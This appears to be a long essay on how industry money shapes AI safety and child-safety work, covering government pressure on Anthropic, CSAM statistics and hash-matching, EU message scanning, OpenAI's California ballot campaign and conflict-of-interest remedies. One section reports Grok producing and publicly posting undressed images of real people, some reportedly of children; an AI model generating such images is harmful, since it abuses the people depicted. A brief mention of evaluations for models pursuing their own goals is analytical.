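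The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, made the administration's general position official. It tells national security agencies to make sure no company can disable or substantially change an AI system they depend on without the government's approval. An army has obvious reasons not to want equipment that its supplier can switch off. But the supplier also could not switch off the system if officials used it illegally.

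The dispute was about how the military may use Claude, not what Claude tells the public, but it still matters for political steering because a government that can blacklist a company over one kind of restriction can threaten to do so over others. Anthropic says the March designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A smaller company might have given in before the dispute became public.

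### Is AI safety the new content moderation?

In September 2026 the Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, argued in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* that AI safety is taking over the role that content moderation played on social media. The group says people who once policed online speech are moving into AI, where whoever defines "safe" will influence what AI systems say and who may use them. It also describes a loop in which companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicise alarming incidents, donors pay journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear gives the evaluators more power.

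Much of that loop exists. OpenAI chose METR and Redwood to investigate its breach, early investors in Anthropic fund safety groups and journalism about AI, and Anthropic's chief executive wants a law that would put evaluators inside every frontier company. The argument is weaker when it connects all this to political speech.

The foundation's main example is Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 sent Facebook's Oversight Board a list of ways to handle Donald Trump's account, which Facebook had suspended that January. The list included delaying posts for seven days and making people answer comprehension questions before they could read posts that broke the rules. The foundation calls this political censorship, and many people would dislike having to pass a quiz to read a politician's post. But the foundation itself describes these measures as alternatives to simply banning or restoring Trump. They would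 have given him more freedom than the ban and less than a full return.

In 2023 OpenAI named Ovadya to a committee that advised on applications for ten grants of $100,000 each. This is the foundation's best link, because an AI company was paying for research on political answers. The suggested research questions included how chatbots should treat public figures and disputed views, and what content developers should restrict. But the grants were for experiments in letting the public help decide such questions, and advising on who receives them is very different from setting ChatGPT's rules.

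The other links are weaker. Ovadya was once a fellow of the German Marshall Fund, which created a dashboard that the foundation says falsely labelled Americans as Russian bots. His fellowship doesn't show that he worked on it. METR's chief executive has advocated open borders, the foundation says, and METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. Trump has led that government since January 2025, so RAND's funding is a weak reason to expect censorship of his supporters.

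METR can point to its 2026 reviews of Anthropic, in which it assessed whether models might automate AI research or pursue goals of their own. A model's opinions on immigration have no obvious bearing on either question. METR's refusal of company money is a weaker defense here, because it addresses financial bias and the foundation alleges political bias. Ovadya and OpenAI can reply that they wanted the public to have more say over the rules, though a critic could fairly ask who would choose the participants and write the questions.

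### How much room a rule leaves to officials

A duty to block a defined kind of illegal content, such as sexual images of children, leaves officials the least room to steer AI answers. The company can read the definition in advance, and a court can check whether an official has applied it correctly. Officials who want to block something else have to change the law in public. A bad definition can still do harm, but people can see it and argue about it.

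A duty to be "safe" or "neutral" lets officials decide afterward what those words mean, so an AI company has a reason to remove anything that might annoy those officials. Suppose a company sells the government $50 million of AI services a year, and letting its chatbot answer a certain political question frankly brings in $200,000 a year by keeping users happier. If the company thinks the frank answer has more than a 0.4% chance of costing it a year of government sales, it can expect to make more money by dropping the answer, even if no official has complained.

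Informal pressure gives governments the most room to steer AI answers because it needs no rule. An official can mention a coming contract, investigation or safety review in the same conversation as an unwelcome answer. It is also hard to prove that the pressure worked. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court turned away a lawsuit by people who said federal officials had pushed social media companies to remove their posts, partly because they could not show that the officials, rather than the companies' own policies, were responsible. Anthropic had unusually good evidence to bring to court because Trump and Hegseth had attacked it in public. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the September ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising such disputes, so outsiders may hear about fewer of them.

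A single document can combine all these kinds of duty. China's standard lists some fairly specific wrongs, such as using a person's likeness without permission, alongside "harming the national image". The officials who register chatbots can add their own pressure.

The same distinction applies to the safety laws that Anthropic wants. Its leaked draft bill would have let the government block a model only over a few kinds of imminent disaster, none of which involved opinions. Dario Amodei's later proposal, to block models that pose an "unacceptable risk", could give officials much more freedom, depending on how Congress defined the phrase. An official with broad power to delay a company's most important product would have considerable leverage in any private conversation about the product's answers. The draft's narrow wording, which safety advocates disliked, at least offered some protection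 against political abuse.

### From "could be used" to "funded for"

The foundation is right that people could use safety methods to control political speech. The training, prompts, filters and search rankings that could favour an advertiser would also work for a government ministry. But this is little evidence of why anyone funded the research, because a donor who wanted political control and a donor who feared accidents would both fund methods that make models follow rules.

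Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a donor wants political control. If 90% of such donors would fund these methods, and 80% of donors who only fear accidents would too, then learning that this donor funds them should raise the reader's estimate to only about 11%.

Anyone who takes funding for steerable AI as proof of a plan to censor would also have to accuse the Trump administration. Trump's June memorandum tells agencies to prioritise research on "steerability", which it defines as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. Yet it also forbids national security agencies to use AI to censor free speech or embed ideological bias.

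China shows what better evidence looks like. Its standard names political content as something to suppress, sets a pass mark, and lists the companies and universities that helped to write it. Nobody has to guess its purpose from the technology. Evidence of a similar aim among the funders of Western safety research might include:

- grant agreements or internal messages that ask for control over particular political views
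- a record of rejecting proposals to measure political bias while paying for tools that classify opinions
- safety tests that count a lawful opinion as a failure when it comes from one side but not the other
- lobbying for laws that give officials power over lawful answers

The first two would most likely come from leaked files, as they did with tobacco. Outsiders can look for the others now, and the public evidence so far mostly counts against a hidden aim to control opinion. Hardly any of the safety papers that Strauss and colleagues collected dealt with moderation and filtering, and Anthropic's draft bill did not cover opinions. Neither fact rules out such an aim, and some company money, including OpenAI's 2023 grants, has gone to research on political answers. But if a funder's main goal were to police opinion, this would be a very indirect way to do it.

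Whatever the funder's motives, a later government could order a company to use a method that stops bomb-making advice to block answers about a protest movement. The memorandum's ban on censorship would offer little protection, because it covers only the national security agencies, any president can withdraw it, and under the memorandum's final clause nobody gains a right to enforce it in court.

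## Is preventing child sexual abuse imagery a separate case?

Defenders of safety work can cite the prevention of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as an example that is simple to justify and has nothing to do with opinions. CSAM includes photographs and videos of real abuse, as well as imagery that people make or alter with AI.

Child sexual abuse imagery does grave harm, because an image of a real victim records a crime and each new copy prolongs the damage. Images of one child have circulated for 20 years and appeared more than 1.4 million times in material sent to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American reporting centre, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Offenders now use AI to make new images of known victims. Such imagery is illegal almost everywhere, and nobody needs it to take part in politics, science or art. The case for preventing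 it therefore doesn't depend on who pays. A filter that OpenAI buys only because it fears prosecution protects children as well as one donated by a charity.

This is a sound defence of the goal, and it refutes the claim that industry money alone discredits a safety measure. But people who share the goal can still disagree about which methods to use, how many mistakes to accept and who should write the rules, and money can influence all three decisions.

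The law is also less uniform for AI imagery than for photographs. British law treats realistic AI abuse images as photographs and bans cartoon-like ones as a separate category. In the European Union, AI-generated abuse imagery is not illegal in every member state, according to *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse imagery online and gets it removed.

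### What the figures count

IWF analysts assessed 451,210 reports in 2025 and confirmed that 311,610 contained or linked to abuse material (IWF, 2026). Of the 449,298 illegal images they recorded, 4,586 (about 1%) were AI-generated. They also found 3,443 AI-generated videos, more than 260 times as many as in 2024.

The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reported a combined total of 8,029 AI images and videos, 14% more than in 2024. If the two years' figures are comparable, the IWF must have found about 7,000 AI images in 2024, so still images fell by about a third while videos rose sharply. Images then increased again, and the IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026).

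The IWF warns that its figures do not measure how much material exists. Its staff search for images as well as taking reports, so the totals depend partly on where they look.

NCMEC's totals are much larger and harder to interpret. The organisation received 21.3 million reports in 2025, nearly all from technology companies. Each report is one notice of a suspected offence. It can contain many files, the same image can appear in thousands of reports, and some reports turn out not to involve abuse material. Companies sent 29.4 million images that year, and fewer than half were unique.

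The number of reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC. This looks like an explosion of AI-made abuse imagery, but the breakdown in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) shows that most of the reports concerned something else:

| What the company reported | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Possible CSAM in Amazon's AI training data | 1.1 million |
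| Users altering abuse files with AI tools | More than 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | More than 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from uploaded images and text | More than 30,000 |
| CSAM in other companies' training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| Other uses of AI, such as grooming by chat | More than 3,000 |

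Amazon's reports misled people for months about the amount of AI-generated abuse imagery. In July 2025, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them. Riana Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon had been comparing its training data with a database of known abuse images, and that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. NCMEC's form had a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies ticked for very different reasons. By the time Bloomberg uncovered the mistake in January 2026, the press release for a Senate bill had cited the Times article.

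Groups that want donations or new laws may find a frightening total useful, though Pfefferkorn thinks nobody benefits from being so badly misinformed. The true figures are serious enough, with about 182,000 reports in 2025 involving people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material.

Both organisations have ties to the industry. Technology companies pay membership fees to the IWF. Amazon has a seat on NCMEC's board and gives it millions of dollars in cloud computing credits. Meta, which whistleblowers accuse of suppressing research on dangers to children, supported the development of NCMEC's software for sending reports to police. Yet NCMEC publicly criticised Amazon's reports as useless to investigators, which is some evidence that a board seat doesn't protect a company from criticism.

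### Four ways to prevent it

Companies can remove abuse images from the data they use to train models. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public list of nearly six billion links to captioned images, included links to more than 3,200 suspected abuse images. Child protection organisations helped confirm about 1,000 of them. Developers had already used parts of the list to train image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion. LAION, the German nonprofit that made the list, took it offline and published a cleaned version in 2024. The findings showed that LAION had checked the data too little, whether or not its motives were good.

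Clean data doesn't guarantee a safe model, so companies also train models to refuse requests for abuse imagery and use filters to check requests and results.

A third method is to recognise images already identified as abuse. Software turns each image into a *hash*, a short code that identifies it, and compares the hash with a list of those for known abuse images. NCMEC's analysts review an image at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. Matching can't recognise new images, so it is less useful against AI-generated material until an analyst has seen it.

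Finally, companies report what they find. American law requires them to tell NCMEC about suspected abuse material once they know of it, but using NCMEC's hash list is voluntary. This gives a careless company a reason not to look. More than 2,000 companies have registered to send reports, but only about 300 sent any in 2025, and five of those sent more than three quarters of the total. A company may send few reports because it has few offenders or because it searches poorly.

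### Promises, and what happened with Grok

In April 2024, ten companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed child-safety principles drawn up by two nonprofits, All Tech Is Human and Thorn, which builds child-protection technology. The companies promised, among other things, to keep abuse imagery out of training data, to assess models for child-safety risks before release and to publish their progress. The promises are voluntary, and much of the evidence on whether companies keep them comes from the companies themselves.

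Amazon's record shows how hard compliance is to judge, because its 1.1 million reports to NCMEC can be read as evidence that it kept its promise to search its training data or that it kept it badly. Amazon did search the data, but it set its software to flag anything remotely similar to a known image, which it said produced "a high percentage of false positives", and its reports didn't include the files or their hashes. Amazon told Engadget that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that it would not have enough information for investigators to act on, because the data came from third parties (Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*).

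NCMEC also listed 12 companies whose reports mostly lacked enough information to show where an offence had happened. The list included Amazon's AI division and xAI, the maker of Grok. NCMEC says both improved in early 2026.

xAI was not one of the ten companies that signed in 2024. Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The research group AI Forensics examined posts from the week to 1 January and found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", most of them women, according to Computer Weekly. That category can include lawful pictures of people in swimwear, so it doesn't measure how many images were illegal. Some of the reported images, however, showed children.

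Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January 2026. It called the reports of images of undressed people "deeply concerning", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026). Britain's data protection regulator began its own investigation, as CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* notes, and so did the European Commission and California's attorney general. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship.

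X limited Grok's image tools on the site to paying subscribers and said it would stop users from generating such images in places where they are illegal (RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*). The second measure makes protection depend on where the user lives, which is a good argument for closing gaps between countries' laws. Ofcom kept its case open after these changes and was still publishing updates nine months later (Ofcom (2026)).

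Musk's accusation is weak when applied to child sexual abuse imagery, because British law banned it long before Grok existed. Undressed images of adults are less simple, because their legality can depend on consent and on how people use them.

### Who may test a model?

Creating child sexual abuse imagery may be a crime even in a test, so researchers can't check whether an image generator will produce it by asking for an example, as they can when checking whether a chatbot gives bad financial advice.

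In November 2025, the British government proposed letting authorised organisations test models for this ability without breaking the law. The IWF welcomed the idea but complained that companies still have no legal duty to test their models before release or to share the results. According to Pandey, Britain has separately made it a crime to adapt a model to produce abuse imagery, and developing a model designed for this purpose carries a sentence of up to five years in prison.

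The tester's independence would be unusually important in authorised testing, because nobody without permission could lawfully repeat the test. Outsiders can often repeat other tests once a model is public. If a government authorised only AI companies and the groups they pay, the public would have no independent check, so the government should also authorise at least one tester that takes no money from AI companies.

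### Thorn and the scanning of private messages

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services to search for abuse images and for adults grooming children. Critics called it "chat control". Many private messages are end-to-end encrypted, so only the sender and the recipient can read them. To search these messages, a service would probably have to scan them on people's phones.

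In September 2023 Balkan Insight and several European newspapers published an investigation of the groups that supported the proposal. It found that Thorn, which had lobbied for the proposal and had good access to the Commission, appeared in the EU's lobbying register as a charity but also sold scanning software called Safer. A law that made more companies scan could bring Thorn more customers. The European Ombudsman later criticised how Europol, the EU's police agency, had handled the conflict of interest of an employee who left for Thorn.

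Thorn's defenders can reply that it is a nonprofit with no shareholders, so income from Safer pays for more work on child protection. Ylva Johansson, the commissioner behind the proposal, denied that Thorn had undue influence and said the law didn't favour any particular technology. It would also be odd to exclude the people who build detection software from a debate about what it can do.

These replies make personal greed an unlikely explanation, but a nonprofit can have a commercial interest too. Its staff may believe that scanning saves children, and that belief may make them too optimistic about their product's error rate. Lawmakers needed to know about the sales to judge Thorn's evidence, and they needed a test of the software by somebody who didn't sell it.

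The law's opponents had interests as well. Companies that sell private messaging could lose customers if people thought their phones were scanning their messages, and scanning costs money. But many independent security researchers also opposed the proposal because they expected too many false alarms and weaker encryption for everyone. In November 2025 the member states' governments dropped compulsory scanning from their version of the law.

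### Why tiny error rates matter

Suppose a company searches a billion images, of which 1,000 are illegal. Its detector catches 90% of the illegal images and flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. It flags 900 illegal images and about a million innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct, even though the detector classifies 99.9% of the images correctly.

| Innocent images wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
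|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 900 | About 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| One in a million | 900 | About 1,000 | 47% |
| One in a billion | 900 | About 1 | 99.9% |

The detector catches the same 900 images in every row, but the number of innocent people it could get into trouble changes, because illegal images are so rare that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than correct flags.

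Human review is slow and can still leave many errors. Checking every flag in the first row for 30 seconds each would take about 8,300 hours, more than four years of full-time work. If the reviewer wrongly confirms one in a thousand false alarms, about 1,000 innocent images remain alongside the 900 illegal ones.

Whether false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged image. If a company deletes a million innocent pictures from a training set of a billion, it loses only 0.1% of its data and the people in the pictures suffer no harm, so it is sensible to flag too much. But if the company reports a private message to the police, a false alarm can lead to an investigation of an innocent parent who sent a photo to a doctor. Amazon's cautious threshold was therefore reasonable for cleaning data but a poor basis for automatic reports.

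The same reasoning explains why matching known images is easier to defend than searching for new ones. Strict matching can have a very low error rate. Software that looks for new abuse images has to classify what a picture shows and estimate the person's age, so it will make more mistakes. At the error rate in the first row of the table, a messaging service that carries a billion images a day would produce a million false alarms daily.

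### Child-safety groups with company money

In California, OpenAI paid for a child-safety campaign that many child-safety groups opposed. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, had co-sponsored a bill on children's use of chatbots. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies fought the bill in 2025, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that October. Common Sense and OpenAI then proposed competing ballot measures and merged them in January 2026, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

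The merged measure would have required companies to estimate users' ages, banned advertising aimed at children and limited chatbots' ability to make children emotionally dependent. Common Sense Media (2026) says it wrote the text and calls the measure the country's most comprehensive effort of its kind.

In March, the privacy group EPIC and child-safety organisations asked OpenAI to withdraw it. They argued that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue, and they objected to a company writing the rules for the harm it causes. EPIC (2026) noted that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric emergencies linked to ChatGPT. The limit on lawsuits is the part most like the coal-scrubber rule, a clause that serves a sponsor inside a law with a good aim.

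The campaign's organisers also asked other groups for support without telling them who was paying. OpenAI was the sole funder of the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, according to reporting summarised in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, and had pledged $10 million to promote the measure. One nonprofit leader said learning this gave them "a very grimy feeling". OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), filed in California in January, does include the words "sponsored by OpenAI" in the coalition's full name. But the coalition's emails and website left this out, so the filing did little good for groups that would have had to search a government database to find it.

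Gizmodo also suggests that Sam Altman could gain because he heads a company that offers age verification. This is more speculative, since a rule requiring age checks would create business for many companies, and OpenAI has a simpler interest in avoiding lawsuits and stricter laws.

OpenAI's later conduct suggests that it does not oppose all rules. In August 2026 it asked Newsom to support SB 1119, a chatbot bill co-written by a legislator behind the bill it had fought in 2025 (OpenAI (2026)). In November it committed $2 million to research on AI and children's safety (OpenAI, *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*). It may still prefer rules it helped to shape, and the group Fairplay dismissed an earlier OpenAI plan as "half-measures" (*Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026)).

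In May 2026, while its alliance with OpenAI was still under attack, Common Sense Media launched a Youth AI Safety Institute to set standards for AI products and test them. The institute has a budget of $20 million a year. Common Sense Media discloses that the institute's funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest, along with several family foundations and investors, but it doesn't disclose how much each gives.

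Common Sense's ratings show no simple favouritism towards its funders. *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that it had rated Claude a "moderate risk", ChatGPT-5 and Google's Gemini for schools a "high risk" and Grok an "unacceptable risk". Anthropic's product did best, but OpenAI's did no better than Google's, and Google is not a listed funder. Four ratings are too few to prove anything, and they may reflect real differences in quality. Bruce Reed, who leads the institute, told Hendrix that companies have no say in its tests, results or publications and that they already "yell" at Common Sense about its ratings.

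Reed also said that setting standards is harder than the technical work of testing. A funder's influence would be hardest to see in the choice of standards. A standard that focuses on self-harm and sexual content would suit a company that already filters both, while one that also measured how long children stay in conversation might not. Someone who takes no company money could check for such influence by comparing the institute's standards with the harms that families, doctors and teachers report.

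### Four tests for a content rule

These cases suggest four conditions that a rule about content should meet, whoever pays for the work behind it.

- The law defines the forbidden material narrowly enough for a company to know in advance what it covers.
- Somebody can measure how often the method misses illegal material and how often it flags innocent material.
- People who are independent of both the company and the officials can check the results.
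- Nobody can easily use the same system against other material.

A duty to block known abuse images meets the first two conditions well, though a few cases will always be difficult, such as older teenagers who look like adults. The IWF often has to ask police or other partners to confirm a teenager's age.

Oversight is harder because the public can't look at the images behind a hash list. Anyone who audits the list needs legal permission, and the list's owner shouldn't be the only one to choose the auditor.

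The fourth condition is the weakest point of every matching system. A hash is only a code, so software that compares an image with a list of abuse images could just as easily compare it with a list of protest posters. Protection has to come from outside the software, such as from a law that limits the list to one crime, a court that can punish additions, and separate organisations that compare their lists. Scanning on people's phones needs these limits more than cleaning training data does, because adding a picture to the list would immediately reveal who had sent it.

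### How far does the case extend?

Regulators and charities already want controls that cover more than abuse images. In September 2026 Ofcom warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegally shared intimate images and deepfakes (Ofcom (2026)). The IWF wants software that blocks nudity on teenagers' phones, because blackmailers pressure teenagers, mostly boys, into sending nude pictures (IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*). Ofcom is also pressing X over illegal hate and terrorist posts.

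Each of these proposals may be justified, but each lacks something that makes the case against CSAM so strong:

| Broader rule | What it shares with the CSAM case | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Remove intimate images shared without consent | Serious harm to a person in the image | The image doesn't show whether the person consented |
| Block nudity on teenagers' phones | Protects children from a serious crime | Much of what it blocks may be lawful |
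| Remove illegal hate and terrorist posts | A legal definition | The meaning depends on context, and news reports may quote the same words |
| Check every user's age | Protects children | Affects every adult and doesn't target illegal material |
| Require "neutral" political answers | Very little | An agreed definition, or any way to measure mistakes |

A different method can sometimes supply the missing information about consent. NCMEC's Take It Down service lets people report sexual images of themselves from before they turned 18. It makes a hash of each image, which participating platforms can use to block it. Because the person affected starts the process, software doesn't have to infer consent. The service received more than 130,000 requests in 2025. Similar services exist for adults.

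Defenders of industry-funded research also can't use child protection as a typical example of it, since hardly any of the safety papers that Strauss and colleagues collected were about blocking harmful output. People who support funding for a new alignment method, or a law that requires age checks, may sincerely want to protect children, but they still have to show that the method or law works and that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

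## What makes funded safety research more trustworthy?

Journals, universities and funders can limit a funder's influence in several ways. The table lists them roughly from the least demanding to the most.

| Remedy | Influence it limits | Main cost | Where it is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Ties that readers don't know about | Paperwork, and it can backfire | Science, Nature, some philosophy journals |
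| Registering methods in advance | Hiding failed tests or changing the measure of success | Less freedom to adapt a study | Clinical trials |
| Guaranteed freedom to publish | A sponsor's veto | Companies may share less | Studies of Facebook and the 2020 American election |
| Pooled or blinded funding | One donor's choice of researchers | Administration, and donors may leave | Air pollution research, the Alignment Project |
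| Bans on certain donors | All influence through that donor's grants | Lost research | METR, one Dutch university |
| Divestment | The funder's profit from good news | Lost investment gains | Coefficient's future AI shares |
| Public funding | Companies' choice of questions | Taxes and political pressure | Government science agencies |

None of these does much about researchers who hope for a job at an AI company.

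### The philosophers' open letter

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but few philosophy journals require it. In July 2026 an open letter by Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender asked all of them to require it. Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest in publications* quotes the ties they want authors to declare. The financial ones include jobs, consulting, grants and investments. The others include unpaid consulting, free access to data or models (which would cover an evaluator's free tokens), and close personal relationships with a company's employees.

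The letter soon had more than 200 signatures, according to the Chinese news report *哲学家呼吁学科期刊披露作者行业利益关系* (Xu, 2026). The letter also urges journals to add disclosures to already published papers, and to correct or retract papers where necessary.

Victor Kumar, the philosopher who objected to the letter, accepts its main request. In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (2026), he argues that money can distort even a sound argument, because readers can't see which questions the author avoided. But he thinks the AI industry's money is a minor problem in a field already hostile to AI. He attributes this hostility partly to journals preferring to publish criticism and partly to chatbots making academics' jobs harder. He is more worried about the Mellon Foundation, which dominates humanities funding and has put social justice first in all its grants since 2020. He thinks disclosing a Mellon grant does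 little good when most readers share the foundation's politics.

Callender replied that an industry-funded minority can still mislead the public, as happened with tobacco even though public and nonprofit money paid for most of the research linking smoking to lung cancer. Kumar answered that he was responding to the fear that industry money was flooding the field, and that professional and social pressures still distort the field more than industry money does.

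Kumar's description of the field is plausible, but he gives no count of papers. Even an accurate count would not address Callender's concern about which papers reach lawmakers and journalists. Weatherall and colleagues' simulations of selective sharing support that concern. Kumar's complaint about Mellon is a good reason to require disclosure of all outside funding, which he says the letter also recommends.

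Callender also fears that disclosure will lead to bans on industry-funded authors. He thinks cutting ties is right in special cases such as tobacco, but he points to options short of that. The University of California, for example, can accept tobacco money, but an offer triggers a special review.

No philosophy journal appears to have announced a change to its rules on industry ties since the letter. According to a comment under O'Connor and Callender's post, *The Journal of Philosophy* would consider the matter before reopening submissions, which it expected to do on 17 August. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* published new rules in October, *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Contributors, Referees, and Editors* (2026), but these cover authors' and reviewers' use of AI.

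*Philosophy of Science* already had a strict disclosure policy before the letter. It requires authors to disclose every grant from the past 36 months whose donor restricted its use, even if the grant didn't support the paper (Cambridge University Press' *Publishing ethics*). Editors see these disclosures during review, but anonymous reviewers do not. The *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* tells authors to withhold their funding sources until it accepts the paper (JESP's *Publication Ethics and Policies*). This protects anonymity, but reviewers judge the work without the funding information that readers later get.

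Readers may also learn too little from a funder's name. In October 2026 the London School of Economics announced a research group that will mainly study the philosophical questions raised by very powerful AI. Good Ventures gave $5.3 million to start it (Weinberg, 2026, *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives*). A paper from the group could name Good Ventures and satisfy most disclosure rules, but only readers who already knew about Dustin Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic would see the connection. Authors could fix this by adding a sentence on where the funder's wealth comes from.

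Disclosure also takes time. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who signed the letter, said he could probably never work out who had sponsored all his conference trips in the past 20 years. Another commenter suggested that authors keep a public register of their interests and link to it from each paper. Leaving out small gifts would be simpler, but Ciurria (2025) cites research on American doctors in which even a meal worth less than $20 affected what they prescribed.

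### When disclosure backfires

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether disclosure protects people from biased advice. Some students estimated the value of coins in six jars, and others advised them. The advisers could examine each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more if they were accurate.

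Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, and in one group a note in large print told the estimators so. The coins were worth $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives these results:

| What paid the adviser | Disclosed? | Average advice | Amount above the adviser's own private estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | Yes | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
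| A high estimate | No | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| A high estimate | Yes | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Disclosure added $4 to the average advice, so the estimators would have had to subtract $4 more than before just to do as well as they would have without the warning. Cain and colleagues found that people generally don't discount biased advice enough. They suggest that some advisers may have become more biased because they felt less guilty once the estimators had been warned, and some may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected.

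Later experiments by other researchers found more favorable results for disclosure, for example when advisers could build a reputation or people could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that these results apply outside the laboratory, because the experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser had lied. A doctor who overprescribes a sponsor's drug, for example, usually believes in the drug and is not lying.

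*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) provides the most useful result for research funding. In its experiments, advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, while the people they advised saw only a small corner of the grid. In the first experiment, every adviser earned more if the person they advised guessed too high. In the second, advisers could choose to be paid for accuracy instead.

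| | No disclosure | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers could not avoid the conflict: average excess in advice | 29 dots | 92 dots |
| The same: people who guessed correctly | 27.5% | 13% |
| Advisers could refuse the conflict: average excess in advice | 62 dots | 8 dots |
| The same: people who guessed correctly | 14% | 35% |

When advisers had a choice, 63% accepted the conflict of interest if they could keep it secret, but only 33% did if they had to disclose it. Disclosure therefore worked mainly by leading advisers to refuse the money. The drop in correct guesses in the first experiment could be due to chance, but the increase in biased advice was too large for that.

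AI safety researchers often can't refuse so easily, because Coefficient may provide more than half of the field's outside funding. A disclosure rule would probably do more good if researchers had other funders to apply to.

Research papers differ from advice about coins because a scientist can examine a paper's methods and sometimes repeat the work. She can use a warning about funding to decide what to check more closely. A legislator who reads only the summary is closer to the students who were advised about the jars.

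### Registration and the right to publish

To register a study, researchers publish its questions, methods and main measure of success before they see any results. This makes it harder to hide a failed test or switch to a more flattering measure. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found in 2015 that 17 of 30 large heart-disease trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published later, after researchers had begun registering their trials. The American government funded these trials, so registration may be needed even when no company funds the research. Other practices also changed around 2000, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

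Suppose an AI company privately runs 20 tests of a safety method that does nothing. At the usual 0.05 threshold, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one "significant" success. Readers will be impressed if they see only that success, but not if they know about the other 19 tests. Registering tests in advance is meant to reveal the others, but many AI tests take only an hour, so a company could run one first and register it afterwards. An outside tester would prevent this by keeping the test questions secret until the company has registered.

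A contract that guarantees freedom to publish prevents the sponsor from blocking findings, though it can still let the sponsor check a draft for private data or trade secrets. In the studies of Facebook and the 2020 election, outside academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over the papers' content. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, judged the research trustworthy but called its independence "by permission", because Meta's employees controlled the data and knew better than the academics what it contained. A company that dislikes these terms can also refuse to take part.

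Outsiders need to be able to check that unfavourable results are published. *Industry-funded research and publishing independence* (2015) points out that reading a paper without a subscription typically costs about $30. At that price, checking 50 papers from one research group for such results would cost $1,500, an obstacle that making the papers free to read removes.

### Pools, bans and divestment

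Donors can also pay into a pool and let someone else choose the researchers. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has received roughly equal funding from the American government and the vehicle industry since 1980. In 2000 it published a reanalysis of two studies that had linked fine particles to early deaths. Industry had attacked the studies, but the reanalysis largely confirmed them. Britain's Alignment Project also combines government and industry money.

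A pooled fund can also keep donors and researchers from learning each other's names, though this would be hard in a field where most people know one another. Pooling also doesn't remove an interest that all the donors share. Five AI companies might disagree about whose model is safest, but all would dislike a study that supported a ban on training larger models.

Some institutions refuse money from certain donors altogether. Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam stopped accepting new funding from groups whose plans don't fit the Paris climate agreement, according to *When Is It Okay to Ban Research (Funding)*. Academics have asked other universities to ban fossil-fuel money (Fossil Free Research's *Open Letter*). Such bans are contentious, and many academics opposed earlier bans on tobacco money because they thought researchers should be free to choose their sponsors.

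METR can afford to refuse company money because it has many other donors. The field as a whole could not easily do the same. If it refused money from every funder whose main donor has a large stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, it would lose Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which together account for about 70% of the outside funding expected in 2026.

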